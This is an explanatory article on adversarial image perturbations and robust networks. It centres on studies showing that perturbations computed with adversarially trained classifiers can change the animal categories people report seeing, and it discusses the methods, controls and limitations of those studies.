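# Image changes made with adversarially robust networks that alter what people see

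## Adversarial perturbations, robust training and what counts as a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make an image classifier put the image in the wrong category. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In a well-known case from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda makes a neural network classify it as a gibbon, although people still see a panda. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had drawn attention to the effect in 2013, and many papers on defences followed. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which alters each training image to cause an error and then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. A network trained this way is called a robust network, and one trained only on unaltered images is called a standard network.

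Perturbations computed with standard networks have almost no effect on what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations of the same size computed with robust networks often make people report a different object. To judge that result, readers need to know how researchers compute perturbations and how large these ones are.

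### From pixels to category scores

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Gaziv and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. Each entry is between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store this range as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so one step, or grey level, is 1/255 of the range.

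A classifier is a function that turns these numbers into one score per category. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most of the networks discussed here, has 1,000 categories. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose there were only three categories, with scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for frog. The probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.14 if the picture shows a dog and 2.14 if it shows a cat.

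If the red value of one pixel increases very slightly, every score shifts a little, and so does the loss. The input gradient lists how sensitive the loss is to each of the image's 150,528 values, and it gives the direction in pixel space in which a small step raises the loss fastest. An attack uses this gradient to change the image while the network's internal parameters stay fixed. Ordinary training uses almost the same calculation to adjust the parameters instead.

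The gradient matters so much because the input space has so many dimensions. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the loss is roughly the dot product of the gradient with δ, which is the sum of each pixel change multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that pixel. If δ points along the gradient, all the terms have the same sign and add up, but if δ is random noise, about half of them are negative and most of the sum cancels. In a space of D dimensions, a typical random step changes the loss about 1/√D as much as a gradient step of the same length, or about 1/388 as much when D is 150,528. A network can therefore tolerate a good deal of random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern that follows its gradient.

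### Projected gradient descent

The gradient is only a local guide, since it changes as soon as the image does. The standard method, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each one. It also needs a limit on the total change, the pixel budget ε, and a way of measuring size. Two measures are common:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in 150,528 dimensions.
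- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 lets every value move by up to four grey levels.

Write x for the starting image, y for its correct label, f for the network, L for the loss and η for the step size. Gaziv and colleagues start from a perturbation δ and update it by the rule

δ(k+1) = Proj[ δ(k) + η ∇L( f(x + δ(k)), y ) ]

The algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image and takes a step along it. Whenever the total change exceeds the budget, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest point within the budget. For an L2 budget of ε, this means scaling the whole perturbation down until its length is ε. For an L∞ budget, it means limiting the change in each value to at most ε in either direction. The number of steps grows with the budget. Gaziv and colleagues took 200 steps of size 0.02 for a budget of 0.1,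 and 2,000 steps of size 2 for a budget of 50.

This version is a disruption because it pushes the image away from its correct label without pushing it toward any particular other label. For a targeted change, the experimenter sets y to a chosen category, such as "crab", and flips the sign of the step so that the loss for "crab" falls.

Researchers can't compute an input gradient for a person, so they compute the perturbation with a network, called the guide network, and then show the finished image to people. They hope this might work because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another with a different design or different training images, and one computed against several networks at once is more likely to fool a further one. Experiments on people test whether this transfer between networks extends to humans.

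### What robust training demands

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, credit Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing adversarial training, and *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with its now standard form, a min-max problem. With θ for the network's parameters, and training images x(i) with labels y(i), the problem is

min over θ of Σ(i) [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x(i) + δ; θ), y(i) ) ]

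Adversarial training nests one optimization inside another. The inner one searches for the allowed perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss, normally with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The outer one adjusts the network's parameters to keep the loss low on these perturbed images. The network is therefore trained to give the right answer throughout a ball around each training image in pixel space, rather than only at the image itself, as in ordinary training.

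This formula contains no human data beyond the labels, so any agreement between robust networks and human vision is a by-product. It also assumes that the original label stays correct everywhere in the ball. That is uncontroversial for a tiny ball, but for a large one it is an empirical claim about what people see, and it could be false.

The formula also doesn't constrain the network outside the ball. A large enough perturbation still changes a robust network's output, and the network would be useless for guiding image changes otherwise. The training budget, the ε in the formula, is therefore separate from the pixel budget of the images later shown to people. Gaziv and colleagues trained networks at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then used them to make perturbations well above those sizes.

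Robust training is slow because the inner search runs again for every batch of training images. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Gaziv and colleagues needed about eight days on four A100 graphics processors to train ResNet-50, a mid-sized network by current standards.

### How robust are robust networks?

Researchers usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refined versions of projected gradient descent, the third looks for the smallest change that crosses a category boundary, and the fourth is a random search that doesn't use gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks. The measured value is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

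Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The best, Swin-L, has 197 million parameters and correctly classifies 79.7% of unaltered images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at L∞ 4/255. The weakest, ResNet-101, scores 71.0% and 42.2%. These figures come from a sample of 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues report 78.9% and 59.6% for a Swin-L on the 5,000 images used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. Sampling error could plausibly explain the difference.

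Robustness is a matter of degree. More than a fifth of the images that Swin-L classifies correctly when clean can still be misclassified after a change of at most four grey levels per value. Robust networks are also somewhat less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench with standard networks of matching design and found an average gap of 8.5 percentage points. The most robust of the 30, a modified Swin-L, scored 78.8% on clean images, while the best standard network on Bunzel's list scored 91.0%.

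Robust training benefits from more data and larger networks. Wang and colleagues trained a network with about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at L∞ 4/255. It also reached 70.4% under L2 perturbations of size up to 2, although it was trained against only L∞ perturbations.

### How small is a small change?

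A black image, with every value at 0, and a white image, with every value at 1, differ by 1 in each of their 150,528 values. The L2 distance between them is therefore √150,528, or about 388, the maximum for images of this size. Gaziv and colleagues found that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

Dividing an L2 budget by 388 gives the average (root-mean-square) change per value on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplying the result by 255 converts it to grey levels. A budget of 3 is about 2 grey levels, and a budget of 30 is about 20. An L∞ budget allows the largest L2 change when every value moves by the full amount. That maximum is the L∞ budget multiplied by 388, which is about 6 for a budget of 4/255 and about 24 for 16/255.

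| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L2 size (largest possible, for L∞ budgets) | Average change in grey levels | Share of the typical distance between two photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 budget of 3 | 3 | 2 | 2% |
| L∞ budget of 4/255 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| L∞ budget of 16/255 | 24 | 16 | 19% |
| L2 budget of 30 | 30 | 20 | 23% |
| L∞ budget of 32/255 | 49 | 32 | 37% |
| One typical photograph to another | 130 | 85 | 100% |
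| Black to white | 388 | 255 | 298% |

L∞ and L2 budgets are not interchangeable, even after conversion. An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, while an L2 budget limits only the total change, which an attack can distribute unevenly. For example, an L2 budget of 30 would allow an attack to turn 300 pixels from black to white, a patch of about 17 by 17, and leave the rest of the picture untouched.

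A change of 20 grey levels is usually visible, above all on smooth areas such as sky. "Small" in this literature therefore means small relative to the distance between images, and a small perturbation may be visible. Gaziv and colleagues had a further reason to treat 30 as a limit. They estimated that people still report the same category when *random* noise of up to that size covers the picture, even though they can see the noise. This may not hold for computed perturbations, since the factor of 388 shows how little random noise can reveal about the worst direction.

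### What researchers believed about people before 2023

A few experiments with standard networks had found that perturbations of this size had weak effects on people, but most researchers assumed that none would change the category people report for an image.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations against ten networks at once, with an added stage that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. They showed each picture to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of masking patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels, which is enough to notice. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but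 breaks its fit with the image. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. In another condition neither label was correct (an aeroplane altered towards "dog", with cat and dog on offer), and people picked the targeted label more often than chance, which is harder to explain by image degradation alone. With unlimited time, the images generally did not fool people, even though a perturbation of this strength can have a larger L2 norm than the budget of 30 at which robust networks later proved so effective.

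In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team, removed the time limit and asked an easier question. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 grey levels. In one experiment with 389 participants, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials at 2 levels, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 85.3% for a network not used to make the images. The human bias was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was measured in a forced comparison. When asked to classify a single altered image, people made few errors even at 16 levels.

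The boldest claim of similarity between human and network vision came from Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They worked largely with fooling images, which are synthetic patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network labels with confidence, and asked people to guess the label. When there were 48 labels to choose from, close to 90% of participants matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected that this figure doesn't show how rarely each participant agreed with the network. Average agreement was about 10% of images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images. They then ran a version with four labels that all suited the picture's surface features. For a glowing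 orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, against 25% by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were chosen at random. They took this to mean that people had been making educated guesses from colour and shape, and had not seen what the network responded to. The objection has less force against Elsayed and colleagues, whose upside-down control keeps the colours and textures of the perturbation. But none of these experiments had shown that a small change could reliably make an unhurried person see a different object.

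## Making people lose the correct category

Robust networks still make mistakes when the pixel budget is large enough. Gaziv and colleagues at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research predicted that, if robust training had also brought the networks' sensitivity close to that of people, people should make mistakes on perturbations of roughly the same size. Earlier experiments would have missed this because they used standard networks to find the perturbations. The group first tested the prediction with a disruption experiment.

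### Four guides and nine kinds of animal

All four guide networks were ResNet-50s, so any difference between them had to come from training. One was standard, and the other three were the robust networks with L2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. A budget of 3 is a common choice in robustness research. The group trained further networks to see whether more or less robustness would matter.

The full ImageNet list is a poor basis for testing people because it has more than a hundred categories of dog, and a wrong answer might show only that someone doesn't know the name of a breed. Gaziv and colleagues therefore used Restricted ImageNet, which gathers 203 of the 1,000 categories into nine familiar groups: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The dog group contains 118 ImageNet categories, while the frog group contains only three. A terrier that comes to look like a poodle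 is still a dog, so an answer counts as an error only if it falls outside the original group.

The algorithm maximised the cross-entropy loss, which does not favour any particular wrong category but can keep rising after the network becomes undecided. A network completely undecided between nine categories gives each a probability of 1/9, which is a loss of about 2.2. To push the loss well beyond that, the algorithm has to make the correct category score far below at least one other. The changes that raise the guide network's loss most therefore usually contain evidence, for that network, against a dog or for something else, but people may not see the same evidence in the picture.

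The group used 14 pixel budgets, from 0.1 to 50, and based its main claims on those up to 30. It used the same starting photographs for all four guides. No experimenter touched up the results, and the algorithm had no data on human responses.

### What the participants did

The participants were 119 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, they had to complete 100 trials of an easier task with two answers per image, and get at least nine out of ten attention checks right.

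In the main task, a participant pressed a button in the middle of the screen, which encouraged them to look there. An image then appeared for 200 milliseconds. It covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, like a picture 6 centimetres wide seen from 57 centimetres away. After a blank grey screen for another 200 milliseconds, nine labelled buttons appeared in a ring, in a new random order each time. The participant had unlimited time to choose the label that best described the image. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, the group used no masking pattern.

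A session had 130 trials. The first ten were a warm-up with unaltered photographs. The other 120 were 100 test trials mixed with ten more unaltered photographs and ten calibration trials. If someone misclassified an unaltered photograph, a black cross appeared for a second. Participants got no feedback on altered images, so they could not learn during the session which answers the experimenters expected.

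Every image in the analysis had reports from at least two participants. Two reports per image can be enough for an average over many images, because the chance errors on single images largely cancel, but they are weak evidence about any one image. If half of all people would still call an altered dog a dog, there is a one in four chance that both participants do, and a one in four chance that neither does. The study can therefore support claims about how often perturbations work on average, but not about which images resist them.

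### Correcting for random responses

Paid online participants sometimes look away or click without thinking. Networks have no such lapses, so an uncorrected comparison would make people seem more easily fooled than they are. To measure the lapses, each calibration trial showed a blue circle or a blue triangle, and two of the nine buttons changed to "circle" and "triangle". Gaziv and colleagues assumed that an attentive person would always get these right, so they counted every error as inattention.

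The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the final conference version of the study, derives the correction. Let γ be a participant's lapse rate, meaning the share of trials on which they choose a button at random regardless of the image, and let N be the number of buttons. On calibration trials, an otherwise perfect participant is right with probability

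p(calibration) = (1 − γ) + γ/N

because a random click is also correct one time in N. Rearranging gives

γ = (1 − p(calibration)) / (1 − 1/N)

If p̂ is how often the participant chose some category in the main trials, the estimate of how often they would have chosen it with full attention is

p = (p̂ − γ/N) / (1 − γ)

Someone who gets nine of the ten calibration trials right has a lapse rate of about 11%. If that person gave the original category for 20% of altered images, the correction raises that figure to 21% and lowers the disruption rate only from 80% to 79%. Most participants needed no correction. The median lapse rate was zero and the mean was 4.9%.

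This procedure can't remove random answers from participants who pay full attention but see only a jumble and pick a button because the task requires one. They will still do well on blue circles, so the formula counts their guesses as genuine reports.

### Why people should be compared with a surrogate

Comparing people with the guide network itself would be unfair, because the algorithm fits the perturbations to that network and not to people. It follows the guide's own gradients, so it can exploit any quirk of that network.

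Like a person, the surrogate network is tested on perturbations made using another network, the guide. The surrogate has the same design and kind of training as the guide, but Gaziv and colleagues started its training from a different random seed, so its internal parameters are different. The perturbations transfer to the surrogate only to the extent that the two networks have something in common. If a person's visual system were another robust ResNet-50 trained from a different seed, the person's error curve should match the surrogate's. The distance between the two curves gives some measure of how much the person's visual system differs from such a network.

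The comparison still somewhat favours the surrogate because, unlike people, it shares the guide's design and training data. We should expect some gap even if robust networks are good models of human vision.

### How far the reports moved

People also make some mistakes on unaltered photographs when they see them for 200 milliseconds. In the supplement's control experiment, the error rate was 11.6% (standard error 2.6 points) on unaltered photographs and 13.4% (standard error 3 points) on photographs with added random noise of L2 norm up to 30. The noise had almost no effect on people's reports, which is the evidence for the earlier claim that people tolerate random changes of that size.

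Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people, although they caused errors in that network and its surrogate at very small budgets. When the robust network with training budget 3 was the guide instead, Gaziv and colleagues found that about 90% of human reports no longer gave the original category at a pixel budget of 30.

This is ten times the largest image change used to train the guide network, and the group notes that the network's errors on changes this large were not guaranteed in advance to mean anything to people.

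Of the networks tested, the guide with a training budget of 3 was the most effective, so more robustness did not always help. The guide with a budget of 1 produced perturbations that worked less well on people, and its surrogate's errors matched theirs less closely. The guide with a budget of 10 matched people's errors about as well as the guide with a budget of 3, but it caused fewer human errors at any given pixel budget. With only three robust networks, the best value could be anywhere between 1 and 10, and it could differ for another network design.

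Perturbations made with robust networks also transferred better between networks. The surrogate's error rates were closer to the guide's when the guide was robust than when it was the standard network. A robust network's perturbations therefore depend less on the chance details of one training run, which fits with their greater effect on people.

People still typically needed a perturbation with about twice the L2 norm to reach the same disruption rate as the surrogate network. That means four times the sum of squared pixel changes, so the difference is real, but it is much smaller than the gap for the standard network.

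The factor of two has at least two possible explanations, which the disruption rates can't separate. People might be less sensitive than the surrogate, so that their category boundaries lie further from the photograph in every direction. Or they might be just as sensitive, but to slightly different patterns. The effect of a small perturbation is proportional to its size times the cosine of the angle between it and the direction in which the viewer is most sensitive. If two viewers are equally sensitive, but this angle is zero for one and 60 degrees for the other, the second needs twice the budget for the same effect, since the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. This is only a rough guide at budgets as large as 30, because the gradient changes as the perturbation grows.

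The second explanation implies that a better guide would fool people with smaller changes. Gaziv and colleagues similarly call their figures lower bounds because they probed human vision with an imperfect model of it. The 90% came from using this guide with a budget of 30, so it does not set a limit on human sensitivity.

### Longer looks at the same images

Given longer than a 200-millisecond glimpse, people might recover the correct answer, as they generally did with the images of Elsayed and colleagues.

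Gaziv and colleagues therefore showed some of the images, made with a pixel budget of 20, for times ranging from 17 to 800 milliseconds. Disruption rates were largely stable from 100 milliseconds upward, and the original effects appeared again at the longest times. At the shortest times, the rates rose modestly or not at all. People can usually move their eyes two or three times in 800 milliseconds, which lets them inspect more than one part of the picture.

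The effect didn't shrink noticeably between 100 and 800 milliseconds, as it should have if it depended on haste, so a brief glimpse is an unlikely explanation. However, 800 milliseconds is still far from unlimited viewing, and the control used a budget of 20, where the perturbation is weaker than in the main result.

### Does a changed report mean a changed percept?

The study's abstract equates "human category reports" with "human percepts". This is harmless for unaltered photographs, because someone who sees a dog and has a "dog" button will press it. With altered images, what people press can differ more from what they see, because the nine buttons did not include "none of these" or "I can't tell".

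If a perturbation destroyed the picture so thoroughly that everyone guessed at random, one guess in nine would still land on the original category, and the disruption rate would be 8/9, or 89%. The measured rate at a budget of 30 was about 90%, so it is practically impossible to distinguish this result from random guessing by the disruption rate alone.

Quite different mixtures of experience produce the same number:

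| Still see the original animal | Can't tell, and guess among nine | See a different animal | Reports that leave the original category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The share of trials on which people really saw another animal could therefore be anything from about a tenth to nine tenths. In all three rows, though, hardly anyone still saw the original animal. If a dog is only blurred or covered in noise, some trace of it usually remains, and people who have to guess will choose "dog" more often than one time in nine. A disruption rate of 90% means they chose the original animal only 10% of the time, which is slightly less than one in nine. This is strong evidence that people lost the correct category, although the evidence about what replaced it is weak.

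Random noise and standard-network perturbations of the same size left reports almost unchanged, so the effect of robust perturbations can't be damage that any change of that size would cause. Neither control rules out a more specific kind of damage. Robust perturbations might change the part of the image where the animal is, or use coarse patches that hide shapes better than fine noise does. A stricter control would turn the same perturbations upside down, as Elsayed and colleagues did.

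The fixed list of answers also can't cover everything a participant might see. If a perturbed dog came to look like a bear, a participant would have no button for it. They might press "dog" as the nearest match, which would hide a real change, or "primate", which would record a change to something they did not see. They might also see two animals at once, with the original still visible under the new one, but could report only one. Dujmović and colleagues had already shown with fooling images how much the choice of alternatives can change people's apparent agreement with a network, and here every alternative is an animal.

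Asking participants how sure they were would have helped separate confident reports of the wrong animal from guesses. In their 2026 experiment, Reznik and colleagues did this by giving each label three buttons, for "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing". Even without such ratings, agreement between participants can help show whether they were guessing. If two participants both reject the original category and only guess, they should choose the same replacement about one time in eight, but much more often if they both see a fish. Gaziv and colleagues have published the altered images and the anonymised reports, so anyone can check this, though only across the whole collection, because some images have as few as two reports.

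The study's best evidence against the guessing objection comes from its second half, in which the algorithm altered images toward one category chosen in advance. People picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Those images were different and were made with a different objective, so the 60% can't simply be applied to the table, but it does make the bottom row look unlikely.

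### Damaged pictures and deceptive ones

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an outside replication. The group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was studying a different question, which was why no network gets close to perfect robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and ship. Part of the reason might be that some attacks change the picture so much that the original label is wrong.

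They trained a very robust network, which correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. It misclassified the other 2,629 altered images. Three people then classified these images and rated their confidence as low or high, and afterwards did the same for the unaltered versions. The language model GPT-4 served as a fourth rater of the altered images. Human accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, and at least 21% lower for each person.

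Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. The group divided these into two types that the nine-button task does not distinguish. They called 39% of them deceptive because most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, and these images often showed a clear example of the wrong category. They called the rest ambiguous because those images showed no clear object.

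Some perturbations from a robust network turn one object into another, and others make the object unrecognisable. The proportions can't be applied to the MIT experiment, which used much larger pictures, an L2 budget and a different network. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that a few were probably hard to recognise before they were altered, and validity was judged only on the altered versions.

The study's main weakness is that all three raters belonged to the research team, so they knew what the images were for. Bartoldson and colleagues call it small-scale and put some of the images into a public quiz so that others could add to the study.

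Even so, the result matters for adversarial training, which assumes that the original label stays correct for any change within the training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues trained and tested at the same budget, 8/255, and about 7% of all test images became invalid. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training produce some invalid images too. In those cases, training penalises the network for giving the same answer a person would.

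### "Wormholes"

Gaziv and colleagues first posted the study in August 2023 with the word "wormholes" in its title. They pictured pixel space as a landscape in which each point is an image and each region contains the images that people put in one category. A wormhole would be a point within a distance of about 30 from a dog photograph, less than a quarter of the way to a typical other photograph, where people report seeing something quite different. The group suggests in the preprint that such points exist near arbitrary starting images.

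The published version has a plainer title, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, and its abstract uses the phrase "strong and precise interventions on human perception" where the preprint's abstract used the term wormholes. Gaziv and colleagues still used the idea in their conference slides, where they kept the old title as an alias and said that standard networks had been unable to locate the wormholes that the group could now easily find.

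The L2 distance between two images doesn't always match how different they look to people. Moving a finely textured photograph sideways by a few pixels can produce a distance of more than 30, yet nobody would report a different animal. On a plain mid-grey picture, an L2 change of 30 is enough to turn 1,200 pixels black, which makes a line two pixels wide and 600 long, enough to draw the outline of a fish. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier criticism of such norms as measures of how similar two pictures look, and their own invalid images illustrate the problem.

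A small budget might therefore well be enough to add an animal to an empty picture, but removing one that is already there is harder. Those 1,200 pixels cover only about 2% of the image, so the algorithm can't paint over a large dog. It has to reuse what is in the photograph, and it evidently does so in ways that leave people nothing they can use to recognize the dog.

Gaziv and colleagues say they don't know whether every image has a wormhole nearby, whether the same wormholes work for everybody, or how often a robust network points to one that doesn't exist for people. They describe the 90% disruption rate as consistent with wormholes being abundant. But that rate is an average over images and people, so it is also consistent with a minority of photographs having no wormhole within a budget of 30, or a minority of people still seeing the correct category.

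## Making people see a chosen category

In the second half of their study, Gaziv and colleagues moved from disruptions to a harder test, targeted changes. They measured how often people picked the intended category from the nine buttons.

### Eight targets for every photograph

The group drew starting photographs at random from all nine categories and altered each one toward each of the other eight. A photograph of a dog, for example, led to eight pictures, including one meant to look like a cat and one meant to look like a frog. This gives 72 combinations of original and target category. The viewing time and the buttons were the same as in the disruption experiment. Altering a photograph toward the category it already shows makes it easier to recognise, and *L-WISE* (2024) uses this to help people learn.

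At a pixel budget of 30, people chose the target category about 60% of the time when the guide was a robust network with a training budget of 3 or 10. Random guessing would select it 11% of the time. On unaltered photographs, people chose a wrong category 11.6% of the time. If those errors were spread evenly across the eight wrong categories, people chose each one about 1.5% of the time.

Random guessing can explain only a little of the 60%. If some people saw the target animal and the others guessed randomly among the nine buttons, the guessers would pick the target one time in nine, so 55% of the reports would have to come from people who saw it. Some of that 55% could still be educated guesses, such as "frog" for anything green and blotchy. Dujmović and colleagues had given a similar explanation for people's agreement with networks on fooling images.

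The 60% is lower than the 90% for disruption, as one would expect, because a disruption can take the shortest route out of "dog", while a targeted change has to reach "crab" even when "cat" is much closer. Gaziv and colleagues take the figure to mean that several other categories can be reached from a typical photograph, but not always all eight. About 88% is a fairer ceiling than 100%, since people categorize only about that share of unaltered photographs correctly.

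### Two methods that failed

Perturbations from the standard network had no targeted effect on people. The group also tried a method that needs no network, blending the starting photograph with a random photograph from the target category and scaling the change down to fit the budget. Blending is a useful comparison because people will see a crab if enough of a real crab photograph is added, so methods should be compared by how large a change they need.

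The blend of a starting photograph x and a photograph t from the target category is (1 − λ)x + λt, where λ is the share of the target photograph. The L2 size of the change is λ times the distance between the two photographs. At the typical distance of 130, a budget of 30 allows a λ of about 0.23. A dog photograph blended this far toward a crab is roughly three parts dog to one part crab, and people still reported the dog. They chose the target no more often than at baseline for any budget up to 30.

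Blending two photographs changes every pixel in proportion to the difference between them, so much of the budget goes to making one background more like the other. With the same budget, a robust guide's gradient concentrates the change where it affects the category score most. It can also use what is already in the starting photograph, for instance by turning an existing edge into part of a leg.

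### Which guides needed the least change

Gaziv and colleagues ranked the methods by the smallest pixel budget at which people's probability of choosing the target exceeded 10%. The guide with a training budget of 3 came first, at a pixel budget of 9, and the guide with a training budget of 10 came second, at 11. These are average changes of only about 6 and 7 grey levels. The gap between first and second place is too small to be reliable, because the group read both values off curves drawn between the budgets it had tested, the nearest of which were 7.5, 10 and 15.

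Blending came third, the guide with a training budget of 1 came fourth, and the standard network came last because it never reached 10%. The preprint also gives budgets for third and fourth place, but they fall outside the ranking's stated range of 0 to 30, so only the order is usable. Readers could recompute the budgets from the public code for *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, which includes the human reports and a notebook that redraws the figures. If the order is right, a lightly robust network is a worse guide than simple blending, and a network needs a fair amount of adversarial training before it becomes useful for this purpose.

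A threshold of 10% is low. It is well above the rate of about 1.5% for unaltered photographs, but slightly below what random guessing would give, so a method that only made the picture unrecognizable could also reach it. The ranking shows where people's reports start to change, but gives little information about where most people see the target.

The type of robust training also mattered. The robust guides in the ranking were all trained with L2 budgets, and guides trained with L∞ budgets had a significantly weaker targeted effect. The norm used to limit the *test* images seemed to matter much less. Judging by eye, the group found the effects comparable and the pictures slightly cleaner under the L2 limit. L∞-trained networks can still work as guides, since the deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues came from one. But most of the top networks in robustness rankings are trained for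 L∞, so a high rank may not make a network a good guide.

### Other starting pictures

A guide network might do well only on photographs like those in its training set. To test this, the group repeated the experiment at a budget of 30 with three other kinds of starting picture:

| Starting picture | How often people chose the target |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the nine animals | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from another source | 51% |
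| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The 51% result is the clearest evidence of generality because the task is otherwise unchanged. The original animal is still one of the response options, so the perturbation has to overcome it. The nine-point drop suggests that the guide depends somewhat, but not heavily, on familiar images.

The other two rows are harder to compare with the first. If the starting picture shows a kitchen, none of the nine buttons is correct, but a participant still has to pick an animal. Any hint of a crab may then make "crab" the best available answer. The right baseline for these rows is closer to 11% than to 1.5%.

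Noise probably had the highest rate because it contains no object that could compete with the target. Gaziv and colleagues note, though, that for some targets the perturbed noise often didn't look convincing. A person can pick "turtle" as the least bad of nine answers even if the image doesn't look like a turtle to them, and the 70% includes such cases.

### New targets and mixtures

The nine animal categories were fixed in advance, but the method can also target categories for which the network has no dedicated output. The group picked nine more animals from a separate collection: goat, koala, lion, lobster, octopus, owl, reindeer, squirrel and zebra. For each animal, they ran 60 photographs through the guide network and averaged its internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before assigning a category. They then altered the starting picture to minimize the squared difference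 between its features and that average.

People's reports again favoured the intended animal, though less strongly on average than before. This is partly expected, because koala, lion and zebra are among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the guide had already been trained on pictures of them. The test still shows that 60 example pictures are enough to specify a target without training a new classifier.

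In another experiment the group targeted two categories at once, using the pairs frog and bird, frog and insect, primate and crab, and primate and fish. The algorithm changed each image so that the guide would give the two categories equal probabilities, and it also pushed up both raw scores. Without that second term it could stop early, because two low scores can also give equal probabilities. Ideally, people would have reported each animal half the time. The results fell short of that, but the perturbations often combined features of both animals in ways people could recognise. The perturbation budget was too small to put a frog on the left and a bird on the right, so the two animals tended to be formed from the same parts of the picture.

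Mixtures of three animals, such as cat, bird and fish, were much harder to produce at the same perturbation budget and depended more on the starting picture. Even a perfect split in viewers' answers between two animals would be ambiguous. Every viewer might see a creature half frog and half bird and choose an answer at random, or half the viewers might see a frog and the others a bird.

### When blending beats a network

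Blending worked far better in an earlier experiment. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered images of human faces toward monkey faces, monkey faces toward human faces, and noise patterns toward human faces. They showed the results to people online and to two macaques, and recorded the activity of the macaques' face-selective neurons.

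They compared several methods. One blended the starting image with the closest of 250 pictures from the target category. A variant first shifted, stretched or rotated that picture to fit the starting image better. A third used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures of one kind into another. A fourth computed perturbations against 14 ordinary image classifiers at once. The last used a classifier fitted to the activity of 22 neurons in one monkey, and altered the starting image until the predicted activity matched the neurons' average response to the target category.

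At the largest change tested, the neuron-fitted network was best at turning human faces into monkey faces, and people classified 64% of those images as monkeys. Blending worked better in the other two directions. The fitted version made people classify 77% of altered monkey faces as human, and plain blending made them see a face in 94% of the noise patterns. Perturbations against the 14 classifiers were generally ineffective, consistent with the MIT result for standard networks.

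The two studies look contradictory on blending, but they differ in almost every relevant respect:

| | Gaziv and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Nine kinds of animal | Human faces, monkey faces, noise |
| Answers to choose from | 9 | 2 |
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds | At least 1 second |
| Average change in grey levels | 20, at a budget of 30 | 14 to 28 |
| Picture used for blending | A random one from the target category | The closest of 250 |
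| Robust network among the guides | Yes | No |

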